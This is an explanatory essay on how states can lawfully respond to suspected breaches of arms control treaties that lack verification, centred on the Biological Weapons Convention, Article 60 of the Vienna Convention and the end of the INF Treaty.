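# Responding to violations of arms control treaties that lack verification

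## Treaties without verification and what can follow a breach

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. About 190 states have joined it, according to a count the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) kept until April 2026, and none of them has a right to inspect another. A government may suspect another member of running a secret weapons programme because of, for example, a defector's account or satellite photographs of bunkers beside a vaccine plant. It can ask the other government for an explanation, and it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect or an ally may hold a veto. It must then decide for itself whether its suspicion is strong enough to act on and what it may lawfully do.

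Critics of arms control have long complained that, without strong enforcement, the United States keeps to agreements while others break them. The complaint appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties written for the US Congress. But if law-abiding members respond to a violation by taking up the banned weapon again, one country's cheating has ended the ban for everyone. Governments and lawyers still disagree about the right response. The same question now applies to draft treaties, none of them in force, that would limit AI development and the computing power behind it.

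### How much checking treaties provide

Verification means agreed procedures, such as inspections and exchanges of data, by which the parties to a treaty (the states that have accepted its obligations) check each other's compliance. Diplomats use the word in different ways. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) found no clear agreement on what verification means for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and described its aim as building confidence in compliance, which is less than proof.

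From the 1970s on, American and Soviet negotiators had a more concrete aim, to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to offset it, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019). Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for the Reagan administration, told the Senate in 1988 that he had high, though not perfect, confidence that the new treaty on intermediate-range missiles would make this possible.

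The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use in war of poison gas and bacteriological methods, but has no provisions for verification. It needed them less than most treaties do. The protocol left states free to make and store the weapons, and a number of them joined with reservations that kept their right to use them against a violator or a non-party, as Goldblat (1997) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. A state that broke the ban could therefore expect its victim to use the prohibited weapons in return.

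The BWC ranks only slightly higher on the scale, and its drafters removed that deterrent. Parties promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, a phrase that Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, reads as renouncing reciprocity. A League of Nations draft of the 1930s had already banned bacterial methods without reservation, while making the ban on gas subject to reciprocity, but the disarmament conference that discussed it produced no treaty.

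The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but its parties have a duty to consult one another and a right to complain to the UN Security Council. Since 1986 they have also been politically but not legally committed to exchanging data on laboratories, biodefence research and vaccine plants. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) groups these arrangements into legally binding, politically binding and voluntary layers, and describes verification as an elusive fourth layer.

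Some treaties further up the scale rely on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons on this basis in 1972, so neither had to let foreign inspectors onto its territory. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, an outside body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, monitors civil nuclear programmes. Later treaties between Washington and Moscow, from the intermediate-range missile treaty of 1987 (INF) to New START in 2010, added data exchanges and on-site inspections to national technical means.

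The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the usual example of extensive worldwide verification. Its 193 parties (according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*) accept inspections by a standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Tuzmukhamedov illustrates the gap between this treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention by noting that all 15 articles of the latter are together barely half as long as the chemical treaty's Article VIII, which sets up the OPCW.

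Even a treaty high on the scale is vulnerable. Russia announced in February 2023 that it would suspend its participation in New START, and inspectors can do little in a country whose government has stopped cooperating.

### Why the BWC has no inspections

The omission was deliberate. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, when most negotiators wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, and British officials thought from the start that inspection was hopeless. Fred Mulley, the minister who presented their case, told the disarmament committee in Geneva on 10 July 1969 that verification in the usual sense was "simply not possible in the field of biological warfare". In remarks quoted in a briefing by UNODA (2023), the UN's disarmament office, he argued that the agents a weapons-maker needs are generally the same ones doctors need, and that a militarily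 significant quantity could come out of "a building the size of a small house or large garage".

The definition the negotiators chose made compliance even harder to check. The BWC forbids agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, so whether a flask of anthrax is lawful may depend on whether it is held for vaccine work or for weapons. Goldblat points out that the parties have never agreed how much of an agent a peaceful purpose requires and need not declare what they hold. He thinks national technical means do not make up for these omissions, and that no procedure can verify a hostile intention.

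The United States had its own reasons for accepting a treaty without inspectors. President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and backed the British draft treaty, as the State Department Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises. The United States meant to destroy its stockpile whatever other countries did, so a treaty would require little more of it. The treaty might also bind the Soviet Union, which was still insisting on a joint ban on biological and chemical weapons.

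Moscow dropped that condition in March 1971 and submitted its own draft. Neither the Soviet nor the British draft provided for on-site verification. In his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told Nixon that inspections would have to be "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR" to work, and that biological weapons were of questionable use anyway. All the American agencies therefore considered complaint procedures "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

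A complaint procedure can be inadequate even when nothing better is available. The belief that biological weapons had little military value made this one tolerable, since a party that cheated would gain little by keeping them. That reasoning would not apply to a weapon that governments value highly, and it fails if one party values the weapon more than the others suppose. The Soviet Union later declared that it possessed no biological weapons, which Goldblat notes turned out to be untrue.

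Once the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), agreement came quickly. They introduced identical drafts on 5 August 1971, the UN General Assembly approved the text on 16 December by 110 votes to none, and the convention entered into force on 26 March 1975. UNODA considers the final version weaker in key areas than Britain's 1969 draft, for example on investigating alleged use. Later attempts to add verification have failed, but a working group that began in 2023 put the subject back on the formal agenda for the first time in 20 years, according to UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC*.

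### Establishing a breach and responding to it

A government that suspects a breach has to establish whether one occurred and choose a response. Inspections help mainly with the first task, and they rarely settle even that alone. Under the US-Soviet treaties, each government analysed the evidence itself, and Podvig and Woolf describe the resulting assessments as almost always a matter of judgment.

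The Krasnoyarsk radar shows that a treaty violation does not always require a military response. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large early-warning radar under construction in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one did not meet those conditions. Moscow said the radar was for space surveillance, which the treaty would have permitted. The radar was of almost no use for defending Soviet territory against missiles, so the United States did not need to offset it militarily. The Reagan administration still pursued the matter forcefully, partly because the violation raised doubts about Soviet compliance with other agreements. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and returned to compliance.

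What can follow a breach also depends on its gravity. Lawyers call a breach material when a party repudiates a treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. Hiding a germ weapons plant is plainly a material breach of a ban on such weapons, but missing a round of consultations probably is not.

Some responses to a suspected violation are lawful even if the suspicion is wrong. Others are lawful only if the accused state has committed a violation, so a government that uses them based on wrong intelligence breaks international law itself.

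| Response | What it involves | Unlawful without a prior breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | An unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid | No |
| Countermeasure | A non-forcible act that breaks an obligation owed to the violator, such as a trade commitment, in order to end the violation | Yes; the violator's earlier wrong excuses it |
| Suspension or termination | Pausing the treaty's obligations, or ending the treaty | Usually; without the other parties' consent, a material breach is one of the few grounds |
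| Withdrawal | Leaving the treaty under its own exit clause | No, if the state meets the conditions of the clause |
| Complaint to an institution | Taking the evidence to a body such as the Security Council | No |
| Force | Attacking the suspected programme | Yes, and a treaty breach alone does not make it lawful; the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with Security Council authority |

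Economic sanctions have no row of their own because they can be either retorsion or countermeasures. Refusing to sell a country machine tools is normally retorsion. If a trade agreement guarantees the sale, the refusal needs a justification, and the government will probably have to defend it as a countermeasure.

A state that suspects a breach can withdraw from the BWC without proving that anyone cheated. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the Security Council, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that it regards as having jeopardised its supreme interests. The discovery of a weapons programme in a neighbouring state would presumably qualify, but so might events that involve no breach.

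Governments often use several of these responses in turn. The United States spent years trying to bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty, then suspended its own participation, and withdrew on 2 August 2019. Force can also come before other responses. According to the Congressional Research Service, American forces struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, during a period of negotiation, and the United States then called for a return to talks.

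### Where opinions divide

There are roughly four views on the right response to a breach. The first is that a breach releases the other parties, because disarmament is an integral obligation, meaning that one party's breach changes the position of all the others. The second is that the ban still binds everyone, and institutions such as the Security Council should deal with the violator. The third is that the ban should stay in place, but the parties should apply limited countermeasures and sanctions until the violator complies. The fourth and most drastic is that force may be justified when a prohibited programme is dangerous enough.

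Much of the disagreement is about proof. A mistaken complaint to the Security Council does limited damage, but a mistaken air strike, or a weapons programme revived in response to one that never existed, could do a great deal. Goldblat observes that only a few states can collect the evidence needed even for a complaint, and that their governments may withhold it for political reasons or to protect a source. Most parties to the BWC would have to rely on what others tell them.

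The four positions also rest on different expectations about whether a response changes what the violator does. The Krasnoyarsk dispute ended in compliance and the INF dispute ended the treaty, although both treaties had a commission where the two governments could raise complaints. Podvig and Woolf attribute the outcomes mainly to politics, arguing that compromise was possible when both governments still thought arms control served their security. If they are right, the choice of legal instrument may matter less than its advocates assume.

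NTI counts four states that have signed the BWC without ratifying it and five that have not signed. A state cannot breach a treaty it never accepted, so other states cannot respond to it with measures that require a prior breach unless it has broken another rule of international law. Some parties to the Geneva Protocol reserved the right to use chemical and biological weapons against any non-party. BWC parties cannot do this, because their promise never to acquire biological weapons applies even if a hostile neighbour has not joined the treaty.

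## The view that a breach releases the other parties

Governments accept limits on their own weapons in exchange for the same limits on everyone else's. If one of them secretly rearms, the others no longer get what they bargained for, and on this view they should be free to rearm too.

The argument is strongest when the banned weapon gives a real advantage that only the same weapon can offset. Two rivals, A and B, might sign a treaty because each would rather neither had the weapon than both did. If B then cheats while A complies, A faces a rival that has the weapon while A has none. Without a treaty, A would probably have built the weapon, or at least planned on the assumption that B had it. A rule that bound A whatever B did would therefore leave A worse off than no treaty, and a government that foresaw this might refuse to sign. A right of release makes joining safer. It also gives B a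 reason to comply, since B's advantage would last only until A discovered the cheating and caught up.

The view that a breach releases the other parties is older than modern arms control. In 1937 Belgium argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that the Netherlands could not hold it to a treaty on the waters of the Meuse that the Dutch had broken themselves. The court found no Dutch violation and did not rule on the point, but Judge Anzilotti, dissenting, called the principle "so just, so equitable, so universally recognized" that it had to apply between states. President Coolidge, as arbitrator, rejected a similar claim by Peru against Chile over a plebiscite in the disputed provinces of Tacna and Arica. He held that only abuses serious enough to frustrate the purpose of the agreement could end it.

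The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) gives the arguments for and against this view. The Commission is the UN body of jurists that prepared the modern law on the subject. Some jurists thought the innocent party needed a right of release as a sanction, because no effective international machinery existed to enforce treaties. Others feared that a state would allege a trivial or fictitious breach to escape a treaty it now found embarrassing. Past practice supported this fear, as the Commission observed that in many cases the state that denounced a treaty had decided to leave for other reasons. The lack of inspectors strengthens both arguments, since it leaves the innocent party with fewer other remedies and makes a false accusation harder to disprove.

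### The rules in Article 60

The Commission's compromise became Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 (FCDO, 1980). The article applies only to material breaches. A state commits one by repudiating the treaty or by breaking a provision "essential" to achieving the treaty's purpose.

The Commission preferred "material" to "fundamental" because a provision can be essential without stating the treaty's central aim. A state may have joined only because an ancillary rule made the main promise workable. On that reasoning, blocking inspections could be a material breach of a treaty that provides for them, even if nobody found a banned weapon. The definition requires the provision to be essential but does not clearly require the violation to be large, and lawyers disagree about whether a minor violation of an essential provision is enough. Ceylon's delegate warned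 the UN in 1967 that it would often be difficult to tell whether a breach was material, according to a compilation by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization.

If one party to a treaty between two states commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. The Commission chose the words "invoke as a ground" because its members agreed that even a serious breach does not end a treaty automatically, and that a state cannot just allege a violation and declare the treaty over. If the accused state denies the charge, the two must try to settle the dispute peacefully.

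With more than two parties, release affects states that have done nothing wrong, so Article 60 offers three separate routes.

- *A unanimous decision.* All the parties other than the violator can agree to suspend or terminate the treaty, either in their relations with the violator or among themselves as well. In the BWC this would take the agreement of nearly 190 governments, including the violator's friends.
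- *Suspension by a specially affected party.* A state that the breach hits particularly hard can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. This works for an agreement that divides into pairs of relationships, such as one on landing rights, where a government can shut out one country's airlines and go on admitting everyone else's.
- *Suspension by any party.* Any state except the violator can suspend the treaty for itself, in its relations with everybody, if the treaty is of a kind where one material breach "radically changes the position of every party" as regards further performance.

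The International Law Commission wrote the last of these rules with disarmament in mind. Governments had pointed out that the other two would not protect a state whose neighbour was rearming. Unanimous agreement might be impossible, and a state cannot hold anthrax bombs in its relations with one country while remaining disarmed in its relations with the rest. Arming against the violator would break the state's promise to all the other parties, but the Commission reasoned that the state might be unable to protect itself otherwise. It therefore concluded that any party must be able to suspend such a treaty without the others' consent. This rule is the legal basis for treating disarmament as an integral obligation.

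Supporters of this right sometimes overlook its limits. A party acting alone can suspend a multilateral treaty but cannot terminate it. The 1966 draft would have entitled any party "to suspend" a treaty of this type, whereas the final text entitles it only to invoke the breach as a ground for suspending. Article 60(5) also exempts provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people. Under Article 72, a state that has suspended a treaty must refrain from acts that tend to obstruct its resumption. A government that used a suspension to build a large arsenal would have trouble meeting that condition, although it could answer that it would destroy the weapons once the violator complied.

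### Notice, objections and older treaties

Articles 65 to 67 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out how a state may terminate or suspend a treaty over a breach. The state must notify the other parties in writing of the measure it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it can carry out the measure by sending the others a formal instrument. If the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has not signed the instrument, the other parties may ask for proof of the signatory's authority.

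If another party objects, the parties must look for a solution by negotiation, mediation, arbitration or another peaceful means. If they have not found one within 12 months, any of them can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. Each side names two conciliators, and those four choose a chairman. Their report does not bind the parties.

An accused government will nearly always object, so a state that followed these steps exactly could wait well over a year while its rival kept the weapon. The convention does not define special urgency, but a discovery of deployed weapons seems likely to qualify. Article 65(5) offers another way to avoid the delay, because a state that has stopped performing its obligations without giving notice can still invoke the other side's breach when someone complains.

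Some members of the Commission wanted stronger protection against false accusations and thought it dangerous to endorse release at all unless the International Court of Justice had compulsory control over its use. The Commission did not go that far, and Article 66 gives the Court jurisdiction only over disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules from which no treaty may depart. For arms control, this usually leaves each government to judge the breach for itself. Sur (1994) argued in *Disarmament and Arms Limitation Obligations* that a state that reaches its own conclusion is inclined to defend its own interests unilaterally, while a common procedure allows states to act together to preserve the treaty.

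The Vienna Convention does not directly govern the treaties that matter most here. It entered into force in January 1980 and applies only to treaties that states concluded after it bound them, which excludes the Geneva Protocol and the BWC. The United States and France have never joined it. But many of its rules also bind states as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of general practice. The International Court of Justice said in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that the Convention's rules on breach codified existing custom "in many respects". In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the court noted that both governments accepted Articles 65 to 67 as at least generally reflecting custom. Custom therefore probably requires a state to give notice and act in good faith, but it is less certain that custom also sets the waiting period at three months.

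### Could a party suspend the BWC?

Suppose a party had solid proof that another was making anthrax weapons. The violation would be material, since the treaty's purpose is to ban the development and production of such weapons. The injured party could argue that the BWC is the kind of disarmament treaty the Commission had in mind, and announce that it was suspending the ban for itself.

This view would face two objections. One is that a lawyer could read the phrase "never in any circumstances" as the parties' agreement to rule out release in advance. Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties preserves any provision in a treaty that deals with breach, so on that reading the phrase would override the general right to suspend. However, the drafters did not mention suspension, and the treaty they wrote allows parties to leave, so the ban was clearly not meant to bind a state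 forever against its will.

The other objection is that, militarily, one country's germ weapons programme may not radically change the position of every party. A government that shared the American view of 1969, that the weapons had little military value, would struggle to claim that it now needed them because a rival had some. A small state with a hostile neighbour and no nuclear ally might have a better case. So might any government if advances in biology made the weapons more useful than they looked in 1969.

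Suspension is therefore arguable but not secure.

Withdrawal under Article XIII is legally much safer, since it requires only three months' notice and a statement of reasons, and the treaty gives no one the power to block it.

A state that suspends the treaty remains a party, and the ban applies to it again when the suspension ends. It can also suspend only part of the treaty, perhaps keeping the duty not to transfer weapons. A state that withdraws gives up the whole treaty, including its right as a party to lodge a complaint with the Security Council, and has to rejoin if it changes its mind. Suspension therefore suits a government that wants the violator to return to compliance, while withdrawal suits one that has given up on the treaty. No party has yet withdrawn from the BWC, and the other parties did not suspend it when the Soviet programme came to light.

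Neither step would make it lawful to use biological weapons, because the Geneva Protocol and customary law separately ban their use in war. A party that left the BWC would regain the freedom to develop and store the weapons, which is a much smaller gain than it first appears.

### Replying in kind under the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol once had its own rules for releasing parties. France joined in 1926 with a two-part reservation, and Britain, the Soviet Union and many others followed its example. They accepted the ban only towards other parties, and they declared that it would cease to bind them towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, failed to respect it. To be released, they did not have to show that a breach was material, give three months' notice or wait for conciliators.

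In a broadcast on 10 May 1942, Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use gas against military targets in Germany. Under the British reservation, a German gas attack on Soviet troops would have freed Britain to do so, even though Britain was not the victim. The threat was credible because Britain had stocks of gas. Historians still debate how much such threats explain the rarity of gas on European battlefields, since armies also found gas awkward to use.

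The reservations were hard to reconcile with the BWC, and its review conferences have urged governments to withdraw them. Well over a dozen have done so, in whole or in part, including Ireland in 1972, France in 1996 and Russia in 2001. Britain withdrew the biological part of its reservation in 1991 and the rest in 2002. Others, including Israel, have kept theirs. The American reservation, made on joining in 1975, covers only gas and has never included a right to answer germ weapons with germ weapons.

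A party that suspended the BWC today would be in a weaker position than Churchill was, because it would start without a stockpile. It might need years to produce a usable weapon, and in the meantime vaccines, detectors and protective equipment, all of which the BWC already permits, would do more for its safety.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The best-documented modern case of release is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987. It banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty scheduled, and each side then had to rely on national technical means to monitor the other.

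Russia had doubts about the INF Treaty well before the dispute over its new missile. Its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had sounded out his American counterpart in 2005 about a possible withdrawal, according to a 2007 post included in Arms Control Wonk's index of commentary, *How the INF Treaty died*.

Washington's complaint concerned a cruise missile called the 9M729. The American case rested on two kinds of test. Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km. The treaty allowed such tests for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile from a mobile ground launcher, but to less than 500 km. Neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself, but Coats said that together they gave Russia a ground-launched missile with a prohibited range.

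The State Department announced in July 2014 that Russia was in violation, without publicly naming the missile. By 2017 American officials said that Russia had deployed it. Russia denied any breach, and later said that the missile, the 9M729, could fly no further than 480 km. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, mainly by installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

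On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. NATO's foreign ministers backed the finding. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice the treaty required for withdrawal, saying it would stay if Russia destroyed the missiles and launchers. Russia did not, and the United States left on 2 August.

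The suspension depended on the Russian breach, while the withdrawal depended on the exit clause, which required only that the United States judge its supreme interests to be in jeopardy. Suspending freed the United States from the ban during the notice period, and using the exit clause meant that its withdrawal did not depend on proof of the violation. The 60-day deadline was shorter than the three months in Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, and the exception for special urgency would have been hard to invoke more than four years after the original finding. But the United States is not a party to the Convention, and customary international law may not require the full three months.

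Russia answered by suspending the treaty. It also promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles until American ones appeared, but NATO governments dismissed the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia still presents its promise as restraint. In Mail.ru's *МИД РФ заявил о готовности обсуждать с США вопрос размещения ракет*, a Russian news report from February 2026, deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko recalled that Russia first declared a moratorium after the Americans left, and asked what more anyone needed.

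The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after its withdrawal, but took much longer to plan a deployment in Europe. In July 2024 President Biden and Chancellor Scholz announced that an American battalion would bring Tomahawks, SM-6 missiles and the new Dark Eagle hypersonic weapon to Germany. That November Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in Ukraine. In *The Oreshnik IRBM*, Lewis and Stein (2024) judged this to be the first combat use of an intermediate-range ballistic missile, though not at its full range. They linked it to the RS-26, an earlier Russian missile that they described as skirting the treaty.

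Russia dropped its remaining restraint on 4 August 2025, when its foreign ministry announced that it would abandon its commitments, according to Lebanon24's *موسكو*. Belarus said in December that the Oreshnik had arrived on its territory. The Czech outlet Volný's *Zelenskyj varuje* cites an estimated range of 3,500 to 5,470 km, which would put the missile just within the range covered by the old ban. The likely base is only 5 km from the Russian border, so moving the missile there adds almost nothing to its reach, and Volný considers the move political. The number of launchers there is unconfirmed.

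Washington cancelled the planned American deployment in May 2026 after a quarrel between President Trump and Chancellor Merz over the war in Iran (The Irish Times, *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe*, 2026). In July, Merz announced that Germany would buy its own Tomahawks and station them at home. *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (Defense News, 2026) reported that Washington had committed to approving the sale of the missiles and their ground-based Typhon launchers in August, and that the numbers remain classified. New START also expired in February (Höller, *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*, 2026), so no treaty now limits American or Russian missiles.

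### Whether release rewards the violator

Critics say that releasing the other parties gives a cheat what it wanted. A government that breaks a ban presumably values the weapon, and once the others leave, it can build openly and blame them for ending the treaty. The INF case fits this criticism fairly well. Russia had considered leaving in 2005, but it was the United States that left. Russia kept the 9M729, later fielded a longer-range missile, and could describe itself as the more restrained of the two.

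Defenders of release reply that the treaty no longer restrained Russia in the way that mattered, and that it restrained only the United States, which had nothing similar to trade. They can point to the treaty's origins. NATO began deploying American missiles in Western Europe in 1983 in response to the Soviet SS-20, and four years later both sides agreed to give up the whole class. No treaty had been broken then, but the episode suggests that a government may bargain away a weapon once it faces a similar one.

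Events since 2019 have not fairly tested this reply. The United States left before it had a missile ready to deploy, so its withdrawal put little immediate pressure on Russia. The planned battalion in Germany may have put some, since Grushko said in February 2026 that Moscow was open to discussing it. Washington then cancelled the deployment over an unrelated quarrel and got nothing from Russia in return. The German purchase may restore part of the lost leverage, but Merz described it as closing a gap in Germany's defences, and Berlin has not offered to trade the missiles away.

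It is also unclear how much the United States needed to be released from the treaty. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, so Washington could offset the 9M729 without leaving. Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, began a 2017 post listed by Arms Control Wonk with an earlier judgment that even a hundred secretly deployed SS-20s would not have had "a very significant military effect". China had never joined the treaty and was building the same kinds of missile, which gave Trump another reason to leave. The breach was therefore probably not the only reason for the American exit, although the Commission's old worry about pretexts does not quite apply, since NATO as a whole accepted that Russia had cheated.

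The bargaining argument is even weaker for biological weapons. A released state gains leverage only by building something the violator fears and being willing to give it up. A government that considers biological weapons nearly useless, and whose public would be appalled by them, cannot easily threaten to build them. Nuclear and conventional forces already give the stronger powers other ways to deter an attack.

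Release would also endanger many more states under the BWC than it did under the INF Treaty. If one member cheated and a second suspended the ban in response, the second member's neighbours would face a new danger from a state that had done nothing unlawful. They could cite the original breach to suspend the treaty too, and so could their own neighbours. Each suspension might be lawful and even prudent. But the original violator would then be surrounded by states with the weapon the treaty had denied them.

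## The view that the ban still binds and institutions should respond

A government may not torture enemy prisoners even if the enemy tortures its soldiers, because those prisoners did not order the abuse and the rule exists to protect them. Supporters of an unconditional ban on biological weapons reason the same way. An anthrax attack in reply to another would mostly kill people who had no part in the first, and a contagious disease could spread to neutral countries. On this view, a party owes compliance to all the other parties and to anyone the weapons might kill, so it is still bound by the ban when one rival cheats.

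An unconditional ban also has practical advantages. It prevents the chain of suspensions that could start if one state's violation released others from the ban, and it removes a motive for inventing violations, because an accusation releases no one. Multilateral bodies then decide what to do about the violator, rather than any single government's intelligence service.

The BWC's promise "never in any circumstances" to acquire biological weapons fits this view. Tuzmukhamedov thinks the promise also rules out retaliatory use, and that the treaty's reference to "hostile purposes" extends the ban to civil wars and internal unrest.

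The comparison with prisoners is weaker for possession than for use. A sealed stockpile injures nobody, and its owner could argue that it protects civilians by deterring attacks. Defenders of the ban can reply that making the weapons is dangerous. Anthrax that escaped from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people. And a stockpile deters only if the enemy believes its owner would use it, and using it would be unlawful.

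### Legal limits on answering a breach

States may suspend or end a treaty over a material breach, but Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention makes an exception for rules in humanitarian treaties that protect "the human person", especially bans on reprisals against protected people. Switzerland proposed the exception in 1969, and the Vienna Conference adopted it by 88 votes to none, with 7 abstentions, according to *Countermeasures*, a chapter of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. The International Court of Justice repeated the exception in its 1971 opinion on Namibia.

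The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians, are the clearest examples of humanitarian treaties. If the BWC is also a humanitarian treaty, no party may suspend it over a breach, however serious, even under the special rule for disarmament treaties.

The Commission set a similar limit on countermeasures, which may not breach fundamental human rights, humanitarian obligations that prohibit reprisals, or any other peremptory norm. It modelled the humanitarian limit on Article 60(5) but narrowed it to obligations that prohibit reprisals. The commentary illustrates this limit with treaties that protect defined classes of people, such as prisoners of war.

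Two other rules on countermeasures better support the view that the BWC still binds, because neither requires classing the treaty as humanitarian. According to the Commission's commentary, states can agree to rule out countermeasures, for example through a provision that precludes suspending an obligation "under any circumstances". The BWC's wording is close to this, but its parties promised never to make the weapons, which is not quite the same as promising never to suspend the treaty.

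The firmest part of the legal case rests on the other rule, that a countermeasure excuses only the breach of a duty owed to the violator. A state that built germ weapons in reply would also break its promise to all the innocent parties, and the rule does not excuse that breach. A party that has neither suspended nor left the BWC therefore cannot lawfully answer a violation in kind.

Customary law also bans using the weapons, even for states outside the treaties. The International Committee of the Red Cross listed this ban in its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law as applying in both international and civil wars. Tuzmukhamedov mentions an amendment to the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, that makes using the weapons, but not possessing them, a war crime in either kind of conflict.

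Whether customary law forbids every state to retaliate is less settled. In 2000 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that reprisals against civilians were "absolutely inconsistent" with their fundamental rights. But Britain had reserved a limited right to such reprisals when it ratified a protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, and some states still have reservations to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. For biological weapons, the doubt matters mainly for a state such as Israel, which has kept its reservation and has not joined the BWC.

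### Whether a ban on possession is humanitarian

The BWC's preamble gives some support to the view that the treaty is humanitarian. In it, the parties declared that they were acting "for the sake of all mankind" to exclude any possibility of use, so the ban on possession is meant to protect people from the weapons. Later review conferences agreed that any use would violate Article I. Tuzmukhamedov concludes that the treaty overlaps with international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars may be fought.

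The opposing argument starts from the difference between owning a weapon and using it. *A Guide to International Disarmament Law* treats bans on use as conceptually distinct from arms control, and describes the BWC as the only global disarmament treaty that does not expressly prohibit use. The BWC also bans agents meant to harm crops and livestock, which are only indirectly connected to protecting "the human person".

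The history of Article 60 supports the same conclusion. If a disarmament treaty counted as humanitarian whenever the weapon kills people, Article 60(5) would remove most of the right to suspend that the Commission had written for such treaties. The text does not limit the exception to weapons too indiscriminate ever to use lawfully, though a lawyer could read it that way.

No international court has decided the question. Article 60(5) is therefore a doubtful basis for denying a party the right to suspend the ban on possession, although other objections to suspension remain. Even if it applied, a party could still withdraw under the BWC's own exit clause, because Article 60(5) limits only what a state may do in response to a breach.

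### Consultation and Cuba's complaint

Even if the ban survives a breach, an institution still has to respond to the violator. Britain's draft treaty of 1969 would have sent complaints about use to the UN Secretary-General, who would have investigated and reported to the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union removed the Secretary-General's role from the final text. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019) points out that this allowed the Council's five permanent members to veto investigations of themselves and their allies.

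Under Article V of the BWC, parties must consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem. They can do this directly or through "appropriate international procedures" within the UN, which the treaty does not define. At the first review conference in 1980, Sweden proposed a standing consultative committee that would establish the facts before the Security Council considered the political questions. Sweden got only part of what it wanted, and any party may now request a formal consultative meeting at expert level, open to all parties. The 1986 and 1991 review conferences worked out the procedure.

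Cuba was the first to ask for such a meeting. In December 1996 the insect *Thrips palmi* badly damaged potato crops in the province of Matanzas, and Cuba accused the United States of spreading it from an aircraft that had crossed the island that October. The United States said the plane, a crop duster on its way to another country, had released only smoke, to show its position to a Cuban airliner.

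The parties met in August 1997 but reached no verdict, which the British chairman later attributed to the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. According to UNIDIR, both governments and many others were still satisfied with how the meeting had handled the complaint. Cuba had obtained a hearing, and the United States had answered the charge in front of the other parties. But if the charge had been true, the meeting would have done nothing to stop the United States from repeating the violation.

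### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Russia had objected for years to American funding for biological laboratories in former Soviet states. The funding came from a programme meant to reduce the danger from weapons materials and disease, and the American ambassador to the UN said Russia itself had taken part in such cooperation for nearly two decades. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of running a military biological programme there. The Security Council had held three meetings on the accusation by mid-May. UN disarmament officials said they knew of no such programme.

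In June Russia sent Washington a list of questions. It considered the answer inadequate and asked for a formal meeting under Article V, the second in the treaty's history. The parties held four days of private consultations in Geneva in early September.

Russia relied on four pieces of evidence, as Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, recounts:

- an American patent that Russia said had possible uses in biological warfare;
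- collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories, which Russia said had little to do with the main diseases in Ukraine;
- a Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol;
- funding from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

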